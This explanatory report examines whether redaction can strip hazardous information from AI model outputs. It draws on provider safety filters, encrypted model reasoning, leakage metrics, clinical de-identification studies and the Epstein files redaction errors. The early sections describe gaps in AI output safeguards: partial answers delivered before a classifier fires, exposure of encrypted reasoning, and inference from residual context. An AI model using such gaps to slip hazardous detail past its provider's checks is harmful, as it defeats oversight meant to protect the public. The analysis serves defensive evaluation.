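# Can redaction reliably strip hazardous information from AI model outputs?

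## What redaction of AI outputs means and how leakage is measured

Redaction is the removal or masking of selected parts of a text so that the rest can go out. Governments redact files before they release them. Hospitals do it to patient records before researchers see them, and call it de-identification when the aim is to remove the details that identify a person. (Re-identification is the reverse step: linking such a record back to a named person.)

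Some questions that people ask AI models are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Refusing all of them would turn away legitimate users such as toxicology students, so a provider can instead let the model answer in part and withhold the hazardous information. Hazardous information is information that could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a method for making a weapon. Providers usually withhold the operational detail, which is the specific steps, quantities or choices needed to carry something out.

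Most measurements of how well redaction works come from outside AI safety. People who handle medical records, government files and interview transcripts have redacted text for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have counted their failures. These researchers developed their measures mainly for names and numbers, not for methods.

### Redaction, refusal and rewriting

The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Specification for digital redaction* (2014), defines redaction as "permanent removal of information within a document". The National Archives' *Redaction toolkit*, written for British public authorities, describes it as separating the information an authority can disclose from the information it cannot. Under both definitions some of the text remains, whereas a refusal gives the reader no answer. Redaction also differs from rewriting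 in general terms, such as changing "on 14 March" to "in the spring", which keeps the sentence whole but makes it less specific. Readers of a rewritten text may not know that anything is missing, while redaction leaves a gap, often with a marker to show that something was removed.

AI providers use all of these. The bluntest is a filter that blocks the whole answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put such filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for customers who use its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, classifiers monitor both the request and the answer, and block requests when they detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company aims the filters at extended, end-to-end weapons work rather than general science, but acknowledges that they sometimes block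 legitimate requests.

Newer Claude models have classifiers for more areas, including cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if one of these classifiers fires before the model has written anything, the customer receives an empty answer and usually a label for the policy area. The customer's software can then send the same request to another model, in some cases a less capable one. A classifier can also fire while an answer is streaming. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer, but the customer has already received that text.

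Partial answers fall between blocking and full compliance. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* mentions work to reduce refusals through "non-harmful compliance", and OpenAI trains models with a method called safe-completion, in which the model helps as far as its safety policy allows. Partial answers are hard to measure because the model may never have written the missing part. There is then no original to compare the answer with, as there is for a redacted letter, so somebody has to decide separately what should be absent.

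Providers also withhold reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text can contain hazardous detail even when the answer does not. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it made the model's reasoning visible, but *Thinking encryption*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which offers Claude, describes an exception. If safety systems flagged a passage of reasoning, the API encrypted some or all of it and returned it in a block labelled "redacted_thinking". The customer could not read the block but could send it back with the next message. The system then decrypted it so that the model could continue from its earlier reasoning.

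Claude 4 models do not produce these blocks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting currently returns the raw reasoning. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 support article, acknowledges that users could expose encrypted reasoning and announces an API change to make this harder.

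Neither encrypting a model's reasoning nor summarizing it counts as redaction under the ISO/IEC definition, regardless of how the block is labeled, because encryption leaves the reasoning in place but unreadable, and summarizing rewrites it.

### Three ways redaction fails

A redaction system can miss an item it should have removed, hide an item without deleting it, or delete an item but leave enough residual context (the text that remains after redaction) for a reader to work out what it was.

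Automatic redaction tools typically fail by missing items. Most use named-entity masking, which finds names, places, dates and similar items and replaces them with placeholders. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) ran five existing tools on artificial contracts, letters, personnel files and medical summaries in Russian and UK English. One of the tools, GLiNER Guard, would mask a person's full name in one place but leave it in the signature.

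Hidden items get left in when people confuse how a document looks with what the file contains. ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?* (2025), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, warns against covering text with a black rectangle, since the words remain in the file underneath. On paper, text covered with a marker pen can still be legible against the light. The remedy, straightforward but tedious, is to delete the text from a copy and check that none of it remains.

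It is harder to stop readers from inferring the removed text. ISO/IEC point out that even the length of the replacement text can give the contents away, because it can indicate the length of the original. Their standard therefore has two levels: BASIC redaction, which ignores context, and ENHANCED redaction, which takes it into account. State Records of South Australia asks that readers be unable to see or "guess" the removed text, and advises that staff may have to block out words on either side of it.

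*Contrastive Privacy* (2026) gives a harmless example, in which language models tried to remove all trace of the Avengers films from 49 Reddit comments. In one comment, a model removed "Iron Man" and "Avengers" but left "superhero movie". That phrase narrows down the possible films considerably, and it was enough to link the comment to another one that listed superhero films by title.

These failures need different fixes. A better detector will find more of the missed items, but it will not remove text left under a black rectangle, and a detector that found every name in the Reddit comment could still leave "superhero movie" behind. The only way to prevent inference is to remove more of the surrounding text or make it less specific. This reduces utility, researchers' term for how much of the permitted content, or of its usefulness, survives.

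### Recall and document-level leakage

Researchers usually measure a redaction system by its recall, which is the share of the items it should remove that it does remove. To compute recall, they label the sensitive items in a set of documents by hand, or generate documents with those items already labelled, and then count how many the system caught. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) collects published recall figures for medical records that range from 86% to 99.6%, so all of these systems missed some sensitive items.

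A recall of 99% sounds close to perfect. But recall is an average over items, and the person who releases a document wants to know about the document. Document-level leakage is the share of documents in which at least one item that should have gone survives. The two measures can lie far apart, for a simple reason. Suppose that a system catches each item with probability r, and that catching one item has no bearing on whether it catches the next. It then catches two items with probability r × r, and all n items in a document with probability r^n. The chance that at least one survives is

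1 − r^n

If a document has 20 sensitive items, the chance that redaction misses at least one is about 33% at a recall of 0.98, 18% at 0.99, and 2% at 0.999. The table also gives this chance for shorter and longer documents.

| Recall | 5 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

By this formula, limiting leakage to one document in a hundred, with 20 items in each, would require a recall of about 0.9995, or one miss in 2,000 items. *BRATsynthetic* (2022), a paper on replacing patients' details with invented ones, had already used this reasoning. It multiplied the miss rate by the number of items per document and the number of documents, and used the binomial distribution to estimate the chance of a leak in a whole collection.

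Assuming independence is a simplification, because real misses tend to cluster. A system that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it at every mention, and a badly scanned page is hard to process throughout. With 20 items per document and a recall of 0.98, the independence formula gives 33% of documents leaking. If the system always caught either every item in a document or none, only 2% of documents would leak, though each of those would leak everything. If no document had more than one miss, 40% would leak. The 33% figure is nearer the upper end of this range, so the formula will usually overstate how many documents leak and understate how much each leaking document reveals.

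Beskorovainyi's results allow a rough check of the formula. The UK documents held on average about 13 identifiers, such as bank card and health service numbers, and about 13 names, addresses and organisations. GLiNER Guard fully masked 95.4% of the identifiers and 88.9% of the names, addresses and organisations. If its misses were independent, about 88% of documents would have something left unmasked. The measured share was 83.5%, so the formula is fairly close here, even though the misses were clearly concentrated in some documents. GLiNER Guard left a whole value readable in 38.3% of clean documents, compared with 86.0% of documents with added typos and unusual number formats.

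Leakage can be lower than this, at least for items with a recognisable form. A tool that Beskorovainyi built on top of two of the others left a whole value readable in only 0.2% of synthetic UK documents. However, those documents came from the same generator he had used to develop the tool, and he did not test it on real ones.

Document-level figures also depend heavily on how "item", "document" and "removal" are defined. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) reports that one set of detectors missed only one of 2,800 mentions of people in 400 cardiology letters, but 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier of some kind. The share was 13.3% when counted by patient instead of by letter.

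The definition of removal matters even more in *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026), which asked a range of systems to draw boxes around the personal information in 500 images of business documents. Even the best systems leaked names, contact details or reference numbers on 96.8% of the pages that had any. However, the test counts an item as leaked unless the box fits it closely and has the right label. Two systems tied for the best score, and one of them was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a tool for inspecting the image. Almost 99% of the items it leaked (on a count that ignored wrong labels) had a box that overlapped them but fitted too loosely, and it entirely missed only about two dozen of more than 4,000 items. A loose box may leave half a name showing, or it may cover the whole name and some blank paper. The test counts both as leaks, so the 96.8% is better read as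 a measure of how precisely these systems draw boxes than of how much personal information a reader could recover.

Leakage is only one factor in the risk of harm. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* expresses the risk of re-identification as the product of three probabilities: that an identifier leaks, that an attacker recognises it as real among invented replacements, and that the attacker gets access to the text. A hospital can keep the last two very small by mixing in false names and vetting researchers. An AI provider gives its output directly to the person who asked the question, so access is certain and nearly all the protection has to come from the redaction itself.

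### Counting deleted words and testing what a reader can infer

Recall has a more basic limit that adjusting for independence cannot fix: it only measures whether the system deleted items on a list that someone prepared beforehand. *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents via a machine learning-based re-identification* (2024) reports that the standard practice in anonymization research has been to use human masking as the reference and recall as the estimate of the remaining risk. A system can score 100% and still reveal a secret if readers can infer it from words that were never on the list. *A False Sense of Privacy* gives an example from medical records and chatbot conversations. After explicit identifiers were removed, a passing mention of a person's speech patterns could still point to their age or a history of substance use.

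Leakage can also be measured by what a reader can still learn from the redacted text. *RedacBench* (2026) represents the sensitive content as propositions instead of words and tests whether each one can still be inferred, so it can score rewriting and deletion on the same scale. *Privasis* (2026) first searches the cleaned text for the exact value that should have been removed, such as the name of a journal. If the value is absent, it prompts a language model to guess it from the cleaned text alone. A record passes only if none of its target items leaks. Because an empty text would always pass, *Privasis* also checks whether the information that was meant to be kept is still there.

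Inference tests can overstate or understate leakage. A model may guess correctly because the answer is common, even if the remaining text reveals nothing. Understating leakage is the more serious error. A failed guess shows only that one model failed once with the knowledge it had, and a reader with specialist knowledge or a better model may later succeed on the same text. Recall, by contrast, does not depend on who is reading. Inference tests are still the relevant measure for a provider worried about hazardous information, because a person who reconstructs a missing step is no less dangerous than one who reads it.

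Both kinds of test assume that someone can specify what is sensitive. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that this is not generally possible for private information in free text. They discuss the cleaning of training data, but their argument is about language itself. In their example, Alice tells Bob in a message that she is getting divorced. Deleting her message would not remove the secret, because Bob has passed the news on to Charlie. Deleting every message that contains the word "divorce" would still leave Bob's question to Alice about who will have custody of the children. To recognize that this question reveals the secret, a redactor has to know that a custody dispute normally implies a separation. It is also unclear whether a later message that calls Alice "single" should be deleted, so the redactor has no clear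 point at which to stop.

Brown and colleagues add that a passage may be sensitive because of context outside the text, and that this context may change after redaction. Redaction can miss even information with a fixed format, such as an identity number spelled out in words. They accept that redaction works for static, well-defined items whose sensitivity does not depend on context.

Part of this argument is out of date. It was about taggers and parsers that sort words into fixed categories, and a present-day language model can easily connect custody with divorce. But a more capable model still doesn't settle which information counts as part of the secret, and it can't use context that isn't in the text.

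In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (October 2026), Ganesh, More and colleagues again made the argument, this time about the prompts people send to chatbots. They read 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that more than three quarters proposed a method for every use of a language model, while more than half did not discuss where the method might fail. All 11 of the publicly available tools they examined were also meant for general use. They argue that what counts as sensitive differs between fields, so a fixed list of words or categories will not carry over from one field to another, and that the remaining words often let an attacker reconstruct what was removed. They call the result "a misplaced sense of safety".

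Ganesh and colleagues accept only in part that an imperfect tool is better than none, because people who believe a tool protects them may share more than they would without it. Similarly, a provider that trusts its redaction could answer questions it would otherwise have refused. Ganesh and colleagues do not object to simple removal when the stakes are low. It may well suit someone who wants help with the English in a casual email and would rather not include needless personal details.

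## Clinical notes: what survives automated removal

Clinical notes should be easier to redact than most text, because US law lists what must be removed. Brown and colleagues accept that redaction works for fixed, well-defined items, and medical record numbers and telephone numbers fit that description fairly well.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) normally requires a patient's informed consent and a review board's approval before anyone uses the patient's data for research. De-identifying the data can lift both requirements, as Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues explained in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (2010).

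HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify clinical notes. Databricks' *Lessons Learned from Deidentifying 700 Million Patient Notes* (2022), a presentation about large-scale removal, presents both. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates and contact details, and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, an expert must use statistical or scientific methods to determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is very small. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

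Recall measures how completely a hospital has removed the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list, but an expert also has to consider what the recipient could infer from the remaining text.

### From word lists to language models

Removing identifiers by hand is slow, and people miss many of them. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of about 87 seconds per note. At that rate, one person would need more than 2,400 hours for 100,000 notes, whereas the software Databricks describes processed almost as many in under 27 minutes on a cluster of computers. When 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for identifiers, their recall ranged from 63% to 94%, according to *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019).

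The early programs used rules and dictionaries. One of them, Scrub, combined templates with look-up tables and could recognise words that sounded like other words. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, a 2008 paper that reviews these systems, notes that Scrub found 99–100% of the identifiers in its author's own test set. No details of that test set are available, nor is the number of harmless words Scrub removed. Another program, for pathology reports, kept useful medical phrases and replaced everything else, so an identifier could remain only if the program classified it as a medical phrase.

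Trained taggers came next. A model learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, then labels each word of a new note as an identifier or not. Many current taggers start from BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018. Labelled notes are scarce, and names vary widely. *Deidentification of free-text medical records using pre-trained bidirectional transformers*, a 2020 paper on such taggers, adds that "anything less than perfect sensitivity may be considered a failure" (sensitivity means recall).

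The newest approach is to give the note to a large language model with instructions. Some teams have the model reproduce the whole note without the identifiers. Others have it only list the identifiers, which ordinary software then finds and deletes from the note. *Morpheus* (2026), a paper on a system for Greek clinical text, describes this second design but argues for more predictable software, on the grounds that a hospital can check a system once and then rely on it only if it behaves the same way on every run.

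### How much current tools miss

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on two sets of notes. The first was 204 letters, some scanned or handwritten, in which Alberta doctors referred patients to rheumatologists. The second was a sample of 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Neither set still contained its real identifiers, so the team filled the gaps with invented names, dates and numbers and counted how many of these each tool removed. The table gives recall and precision (the share of removed words that were identifiers).

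| Tool | Recall, Alberta | Precision, Alberta | Recall, MIMIC-III | Precision, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (large language model) | 99% | 75% | 94% | 73% |
| ClinicalBERT (trained tagger) | 93% | 20% | 95% | 89% |
| Deidentify (tagger plus rules) | 78% | 25% | 83% | 79% |
| Presidio (general-purpose tool) | 76% | 17% | 80% | 34% |

Llama 3.3 missed 66 of 7,280 identifying words in the Alberta letters, or about one for every three letters. In the discharge summaries it missed 8,861, more than four per summary. The summaries contain about 71 identifying words each, so even ClinicalBERT, which caught 95%, would leave at least one in nearly every summary if its misses were independent. ClinicalBERT also had an advantage on the summaries because its developers had trained it on MIMIC-III. All three tools that the team compared by note length did worse on longer notes.

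Precision on the Alberta letters was low partly because the team did not count the names of doctors and clinics as identifiers, so a tool that removed them was marked wrong.

A small model with the right training can beat a large one that is only given instructions. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on 1,000 MIMIC-III summaries, and it reached 99% recall and 99% precision. Llama and Qwen models with 70 billion or more parameters reached 97% recall and 75–80% precision, and BERT was about 200 times faster. These large models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Many hospitals would hesitate to use the best new models, though, because they run on a provider's computers, so the hospital would have to send out notes that still contain identifiers.

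Published recall figures are hard to compare. In a survey of work on language models, Aghakasiri and colleagues found that GPT-4's reported recall ranged from 75% to 97% on versions of one labelled collection of US hospital notes, known as i2b2 or n2c2. The teams used different instructions and different portions of the collection. Some papers report only accuracy, the share of all words that the model labels correctly. Most words in a note are not identifiers, so accuracy is high almost regardless of how many identifiers the model misses. In one test on 100 discharge summaries, GPT-4 had 99% accuracy and 83% recall.

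A redaction tool's score can depend as much on which identifiers are counted as on the tool itself. Wiest and colleagues reported that a Llama 3 model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters in 250 German clinical letters. *Morpheus* points out that they looked only for the patient's name, date of birth, identification number and address. The system in *Morpheus* left 271 identifiers in its Greek test notes, but 254 of those were dates of care or identifiers of institutions, which the German test did not count, so at most 17 would have been misses under that test.

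Even the human labels used to score de-identification tools may be incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports identifiers that both the tools and the labels had missed. Missing these identifiers doesn't lower a tool's measured recall, because recall counts only labelled items.

### Moving to another hospital

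A hospital that buys or downloads a tool usually has to rely on recall measured on somebody else's notes, and recall can be much lower on the hospital's own. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a tagger trained on i2b2 found 39% of the names in nursing notes from PhysioNet, a public archive of medical data. Dictionary-based tools, the oldest kind, found 97%. This is probably because they match names against a list regardless of the surrounding words, while a tagger relies partly on those words, and nurses write differently from the doctors whose notes it was trained on.

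Zambare and colleagues measured the effect by training models on the Alberta letters and testing them on MIMIC-III. The recall of Qwen-7B, a mid-sized language model, fell from 90% on other Alberta letters to 64% on MIMIC-III, and that of Llama-8B fell from 97% to 85%. Llama-70B, which was given instructions but not trained on the letters, kept its recall at 97–98%, but its precision fell from 92% to 70%, meaning that many more of the words it removed should have been left in.

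BERT's recall hardly dropped, at 99% on the Alberta letters and 98% on MIMIC-III. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than moving a model between real hospitals, because the same software library generated the invented identifiers in both sets. BERT may have learned what that library's names and addresses look like.

A further experiment supports this suspicion. The team replaced the typical US identifiers in the MIMIC-III notes with ones drawn from Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali settings and changed nothing else. BERT's recall fell to between 75% and 83%. If the same happens with real notes, the tool protects patients less well when their names are less common in the region. The team found no comparable gap between men's and women's names.

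More varied training largely closed the gap. When BERT was trained on several kinds of identifier, it recognised at least 98% of those from a kind it had not seen. But these identifiers also came from the same library, and real names and addresses vary more than the library's. The developers of trained taggers advise hospitals to test a tool on their own notes before using it, and the drop to 39% supports that advice.

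### Clinical facts removed by mistake

Removing too much can make a note less useful, though it does not expose anyone. If the software mistakes a drug's name for a surname and removes it, a researcher may not be able to tell which drug the note mentioned. This error counts the same in a precision score as removing a harmless "the".

Aghakasiri and colleagues took 500 wrong removals by each of three tools on each set of notes. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal changed a clinically relevant fact. Llama 3.3's wrong removals did so in 89 of 500 cases in the Alberta letters and 252 of 500 in the discharge summaries. Physicians rated about three quarters of these changes as serious. The lost facts included medications, diagnoses, test results and parts of the patient's history.

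If the samples are representative, Llama 3.3 damaged about two clinical facts per Alberta letter, and each of the other two tools damaged about four. A larger share of Llama 3.3's wrong removals affected clinical facts, compared with only 14 and 22 of the other tools' 500 sampled wrong removals, but those tools made many more wrong removals in total. On the discharge summaries, the same calculation gives about 13 damaged facts per summary for Llama 3.3, 14 for Deidentify and 4 for ClinicalBERT. On each set of notes, the tool with the highest recall of the three also had the fewest estimated damaged clinical facts.

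These counts include only wrong removals. A language model that regenerates the whole note can also change words unrelated to identifiers, and a reader would see no gap where a word was changed.

Checking for lost facts by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for an automatic measure. An existing one uses a model to predict a note's diagnosis codes before and after removal, then compares the two lists. Aghakasiri and colleagues tested it against human judgments of individual sentences and found almost no correlation on the discharge summaries and a slightly negative one on the letters. Many relevant facts, such as a patient's job or family situation, do not affect the codes. Their own measure uses a language model to check whether each short stretch of text has lost clinical meaning. Its results correlated more strongly with the human judgments on the letters (0.78) than on the summaries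 (0.40).

### What the remaining text gives away

Even a tool that followed the list perfectly would leave the patient's illness, treatment and circumstances in the note. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025), a study of clinical text for secure research facilities, sorted such indirect clues into six categories, found that they often occurred together, and concluded that they were "not edge cases". A patient's age and number of contacts with the health service also made identification easier.

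Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that no list of identifiers to remove, however careful, can solve this. Who a person is influences which illnesses they have and what else appears in their notes, such as a hobby. Removing the date of birth and ZIP code leaves those traces in place. In their invented example, a reader can guess that a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage is an adult woman in a wealthy neighbourhood. They consider complete privacy incompatible with clinical usefulness because the medical content that makes a note useful is also a clue to identity.

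To test this, they collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and ran them through a removal tool called Philter. They then trained BERT to predict six facts from what remained: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer, and the year and month of the note. The model did better than guessing on all six, even when trained on only 1,000 notes.

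The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. Sex is not one of the 18 identifiers, and most notes are full of "he" or "she", so this does not show that removal failed. The borough is a fairer test, because Safe Harbor requires removing places smaller than a state. On AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect discrimination, the model scored 82.8 for borough on the original notes, 78.4 on the de-identified notes, and 58.6 when it had only the diagnosis.

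The small gap between 82.8 and 78.4 does not fully support the conclusion of Jiang and colleagues that most of the risk comes from content the law treats as safe. Philter misses some identifiers (Zambare and colleagues cite a test in which its recall was 92%), so part of the 78.4 could come from street or clinic names it left in. The 82.8 is also a modest score for notes with nothing removed, perhaps because few of them mentioned an address or because BERT made poor use of the addresses. The diagnosis-only result cannot come from missed identifiers, but it is not far above guessing.

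Knowing someone's borough is also a long way from knowing their name. To estimate the risk of re-identification, the team assumed that an attacker uses the predicted facts to search a database of all the patients and picks one at random from those who match. The chance of success is then

(chance that the right patient is among the matches) × 1 / (number of matches)

For example, if the right patient was among the matches half the time and there were 150 matches, the chance of picking the right patient would be 0.33%. An attacker who accepts only the most likely value for each fact gets few matches, but these often exclude the right patient. Accepting several values means searching a larger group. The team tried every combination, and the highest risk they found was 0.34%, about one in 300. An attacker who guessed the most common value of each fact would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time,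 about one in 11,000.

The 0.34% is a calculation, and nobody identified a patient in this experiment. The calculation assumes the attacker has a complete patient database and notes with known answers to train on, which few outsiders would have. In other ways, it may understate the risk, because BERT is small and old by current standards, and a real attacker could use social media to narrow down the matches instead of picking at random. An attacker would also need access to the notes. In the UK, for instance, researchers may have to work on de-identified notes inside secure data environments, one of the extra protections that *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* discusses.

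Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to larger populations, getting about 170 patients for a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and more than 800,000 people for all US urban residents. The second figure is hard to defend because the same six facts would match roughly a thousand times as many people in a database a thousand times as large, so the risk for each person would be far lower. They acknowledge that whether 0.34% is acceptable in a single hospital system is a policy question. Patients with rare conditions probably face a higher risk than average.

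*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) reports a much larger number: a commercial removal tool from Microsoft Azure left 74% of the information in a dataset called MedQA unprotected. The study assumed that the attacker already knew a few things about the person, such as regular social activities or a recent job loss, from personal acquaintance or social media. The attacker looks for the de-identified record that best fits these facts and reads the rest of it. To score the attack, Xin and colleagues split each original record into short claims, then had a language model judge how much the matched record revealed about the claims the attacker did not already know.

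The 74% is therefore a share of information, not of patients identified or identifiers missed. MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams, and their patients are fictional and mostly nameless, so the tool had little to remove. Most of the rest is symptoms and medical history, which Safe Harbor is designed to leave in. The result does show that removing identifiers does little to protect a patient from an acquaintance who can recognise the record.

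Public datasets like MedQA can also make removal look weaker than it is in tests of this kind, because a language model may have been trained on the original text and "recover" a detail from memory. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using private notes and a version of BERT trained only on general text.

### Hiding missed identifiers among invented ones

The best evidence in favour of de-identification comes from a method that allows for missed identifiers. The software replaces each identifier it finds with a realistic invented one, instead of leaving a gap or a label. A note might then mention Mr. Jones and his son Doug, where "Jones" is invented and "Doug" is a real name the software missed. The reader has no obvious way to tell which is which. If the software had left a gap in place of "Jones", the reader would know that "Doug" was real.

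This method is known as hiding in plain sight. Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, estimated that it could lift systems with a recall of 94–98% to an effective rate above 99%, if their results carried over to such systems. The effective rate treats a missed identifier as safe when readers fail to recognise it as real. If a system has recall r, and readers recognise a share d of the identifiers it missed, the effective rate is

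1 − (1 − r) × d

With a recall of 95% and readers who recognise one missed identifier in ten, this comes to 99.5%.

Later tests with determined attackers found a higher d. In one, four readers searched 200 documents from two healthcare organisations for real identifiers that automated removal had missed and left among invented ones. On average, they found 27% of the real identifiers, and only 37% of the items they picked out were real. They found 45% of organisations' names, the highest rate for any type of identifier, 23% of patients' names, and 9% of ages, the lowest. Readers from inside the institution found 32% of the missed identifiers and outsiders found 22%, so some familiarity with the place helped.

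A more methodical attack did much better. It used 800 notes from a healthcare system in Washington State, in which the hospital's tagger had missed 310 identifiers. In half of the notes, the attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier, whether real or invented, and trained a new tagger on the result. This tagger imitated the hospital's and tended to miss the same things. The attacker then ran it on the other half and looked by hand for identifiers it had not tagged, assuming the hospital's tagger had missed them too. This exposed 211 of the 310 real identifiers, or 68%.

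At a recall of 95%, the four readers' success rate gives an effective recall of 98.7%, and the imitation attack gives 96.6%. Against the stronger attack, then, the invented identifiers helped only about as much as raising recall by 1.5 percentage points. They did leave the attacker unsure which identifiers were real. The attacker picked out 211 real identifiers but also 191 invented ones, so any single guess was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. An attacker who could check the names against another source would have less trouble.

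Hospitals already use automated removal on clinical notes. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a routine process in which software flags names, places and addresses and replaces them with invented ones. Staff then check the results. When the paper was written, the replacement names matched the patient's gender but not their ethnicity.

The choice of substitutes can give a missed name away. If the software replaces "Smith" with "Jones" throughout a note but misses one mention, the single "Smith" looks out of place among the many mentions of "Jones". Using a different substitute at each mention hides the missed name better but makes the note harder to follow. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* proposes a compromise in which the substitute changes at random from time to time. In the paper's calculations,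 this reduced leakage on two collections of real notes, but the paper leaves tests against imitation attacks and attacks by language models to future work.

The test with the four readers dates from 2020 and the imitation attack from 2019, before language models could do this kind of searching well. The imitation attack required someone to mark up 400 notes by hand, which a current model could probably do in minutes. Invented names also don't disguise a diagnosis or a course of treatment, which must stay accurate for the notes to be any use in research.

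## Government and court documents: blacked-out text that could still be read

Hospital software usually fails by missing an identifier. Government staff and lawyers also miss things they should redact, but sometimes they cover the right passage with a black box and publish a file that still contains the words. Both errors occurred when the US Justice Department released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, and reporters did not always distinguish between them.

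### The December 2025 Epstein files

Epstein, a financier whom federal prosecutors had charged with sex trafficking, died in jail in New York in 2019 before trial. On 19 November 2025, President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its records on him and required it to black out victims' identities. The first large release, on 19 December, contained 4,085 PDF files totaling 9,659 pages.

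Readers soon found that they could recover blacked-out text from documents on the Justice Department's website. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* confirmed this for some documents and described it as one of several errors in a hurried release.

The PDF Association, an industry body for the file format, examined the files and reached a different conclusion. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, checked a small random selection of the newly released PDFs and found no recoverable text under the black boxes. He also looked into several press and social media reports and found that the faulty documents they described were older court exhibits, which had black boxes drawn over text that was still in the file. The new files are easy to recognize because every page has a serial number beginning with "EFTA". The Guardian's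 coverage of the fault pictured one of the new files, although that file's redactions were sound.

Wyatt blamed the old exhibits on the department's past procedures. Marshall Cohen, a CNN reporter, traced the error to a complaint that lawyers for the US Virgin Islands filed against Epstein's estate in February 2021. The complaint became an exhibit in a related case in 2022, with the error still in it, and the department later posted that whole case on its website. The exposed paragraph contained an allegation about the role of Epstein's long-time lawyer in his charitable foundation. Cohen's more specific account indicates that the department republished the error but did not create it. The department could still have caught it, since software that detects text under black boxes has existed since at least 2011.

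The new files were safe because the department had turned each page into an image that included the black boxes, leaving nothing underneath them. It had also run text-recognition software on the images and stored the output as an invisible layer so that people could search the pages. This output was often garbled, and a reader who came across it could easily mistake it for hidden text, which may explain some of the false alarms. *Redaction Text Layer Forensic Analysis* (2026) examined two December files that people had cited as badly redacted and found that the "exposed" text was a garbled copy of words that were visible anyway. The analysis is anonymous and covers only two files, but its findings agree with Wyatt's.

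Some of the December files could still be faulty. Wyatt acknowledges that his small sample could have missed a few, and he looked only briefly at another 10,593 PDFs that the department released within a week.

### Names left in the January 2026 files

On 30 January 2026, the department published its largest batch without blacking out many victims' names. The Wall Street Journal searched for the full names of 47 victims and found 43 unredacted, including those of more than two dozen people who were minors when they were abused. Several names appeared more than 100 times, according to To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims*, which carries the Journal's story.

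Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the errors affected ".001%" of the material. The department has released more than 3 million pages, so that would be about 30 pages. Yet within days it had taken down "several thousand documents", according to The Pulse of NH's *Epstein files*. Blanche may have meant one page in a thousand, or about 3,000 pages, which would be closer to the number of documents removed.

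Even a correct share of pages would be a poor measure of the risk to a victim, because one missed mention can identify her. The Journal's figure for the share of victims exposed is 91%, which may be too high for victims as a whole. Lawyers had given the department a list of 350 names and, soon after the release, said that the department had exposed nearly 100 people. That would be under 30% of the list if all of them were on it. But this was an early count, and the true share may well lie between the two figures.

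The department had received the list on 4 December, and the lawyers were alarmed that nobody had searched the files for those names before publication. Such a search would have caught many of them, since the exposed names turned up in the website's own search function, but it would not have caught everything. A search can miss a name that text-recognition software has garbled, and a list of full names doesn't cover every way of referring to a person. In a letter to federal judges, quoted by WYSU (2026), the department acknowledged that victims and their lawyers were still sending in new identifiers "such as nicknames, email addresses, and family names".

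Some of the errors are hard to explain by a faulty list. In a 2008 email, ten victims' names were blacked out but one in the middle was not. In a list from 2016, only one name was hidden. Associated Press reporters found names that the department had redacted in one document but left readable in another version of the same file, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. In the January files, they also found text that readers could easily uncover beneath redactions, a fault that Wyatt had not found in the December files.

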